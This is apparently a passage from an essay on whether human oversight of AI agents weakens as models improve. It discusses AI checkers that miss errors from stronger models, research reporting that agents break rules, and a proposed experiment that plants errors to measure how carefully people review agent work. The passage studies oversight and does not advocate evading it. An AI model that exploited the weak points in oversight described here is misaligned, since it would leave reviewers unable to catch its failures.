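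The results from Zhou, Xu and colleagues are a reason for caution about AI checkers, which also struggled with the errors of stronger models. GPT-4o was little better than a much smaller model at checking the strongest ones. But the checkers in the study were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and they judged answers to test questions. Newer checkers will be better, and a checker that can run a program or look up a fact doesn't have to rely on whether the reasoning looks sound. It is not yet known whether checkers improve as fast as the models they check.

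People can also check plans and outcomes instead of individual commands. Someone who stops reading commands but starts writing better tests hasn't become complacent. This argument is strong when a good outcome is easy to recognise and a bad one is easy to undo, but weak for silent failures, like the defects that most programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed.

People might learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an agent's actions is much more demanding than evaluating the pages a search engine returns. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough when the systems keep changing. They seem right that agents demand more of people, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests that people are already adapting to some extent.

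Finally, better alignment, meaning that systems more dependably do what people intend, could reduce failures faster than attention fades. A large enough drop in failures outweighs even a complete loss of attention, provided the workload and the stakes don't grow. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models break rules less often, which is a sign of progress.

Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated the advances needed to make oversight unnecessary. They also argue that some failures are unavoidable, because people want different and sometimes conflicting things from the same system. Both points are good reasons not to abandon oversight now. But the case against the prediction only requires the failure rate to fall faster than the amount of work and the stakes rise, as it did in aviation, and that can happen without perfect systems.

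This seems quite plausible for routine work with limited permissions, where a bad mistake is a nuisance and somebody will eventually notice it. It is much less reassuring when companies give an agent new powers as soon as it becomes more reliable. The riskier work then offsets some of the safety gain, and companies can't judge from the agent's record on the old work whether it offsets too much.

### What nobody has measured

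A direct test would compare how many failures people catch in successive models. The survey by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues came fairly close, since people judged whether models' answers were right. But it reported the results by question difficulty, not by model generation, and people judged single answers without gaining experience with a particular system.

A good test would randomly assign people to work with an older or a newer model for several weeks. Researchers would plant the same errors in both models' work. If people with the newer model caught fewer of these, they were probably checking less, because the errors were identical. The researchers would also measure what share of each model's own errors people caught. If this share dropped more with the newer model than the share of planted errors did, that would suggest the newer model's own errors were harder to see.

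In the test, some people should give both models the same tasks, and others should choose their own. If only the people with fixed tasks became less careful, the others would be staying alert because they had moved to harder work. An AI company could run most of this experiment with its own staff, since it already has the older models, records of their work and people who review AI work every day.
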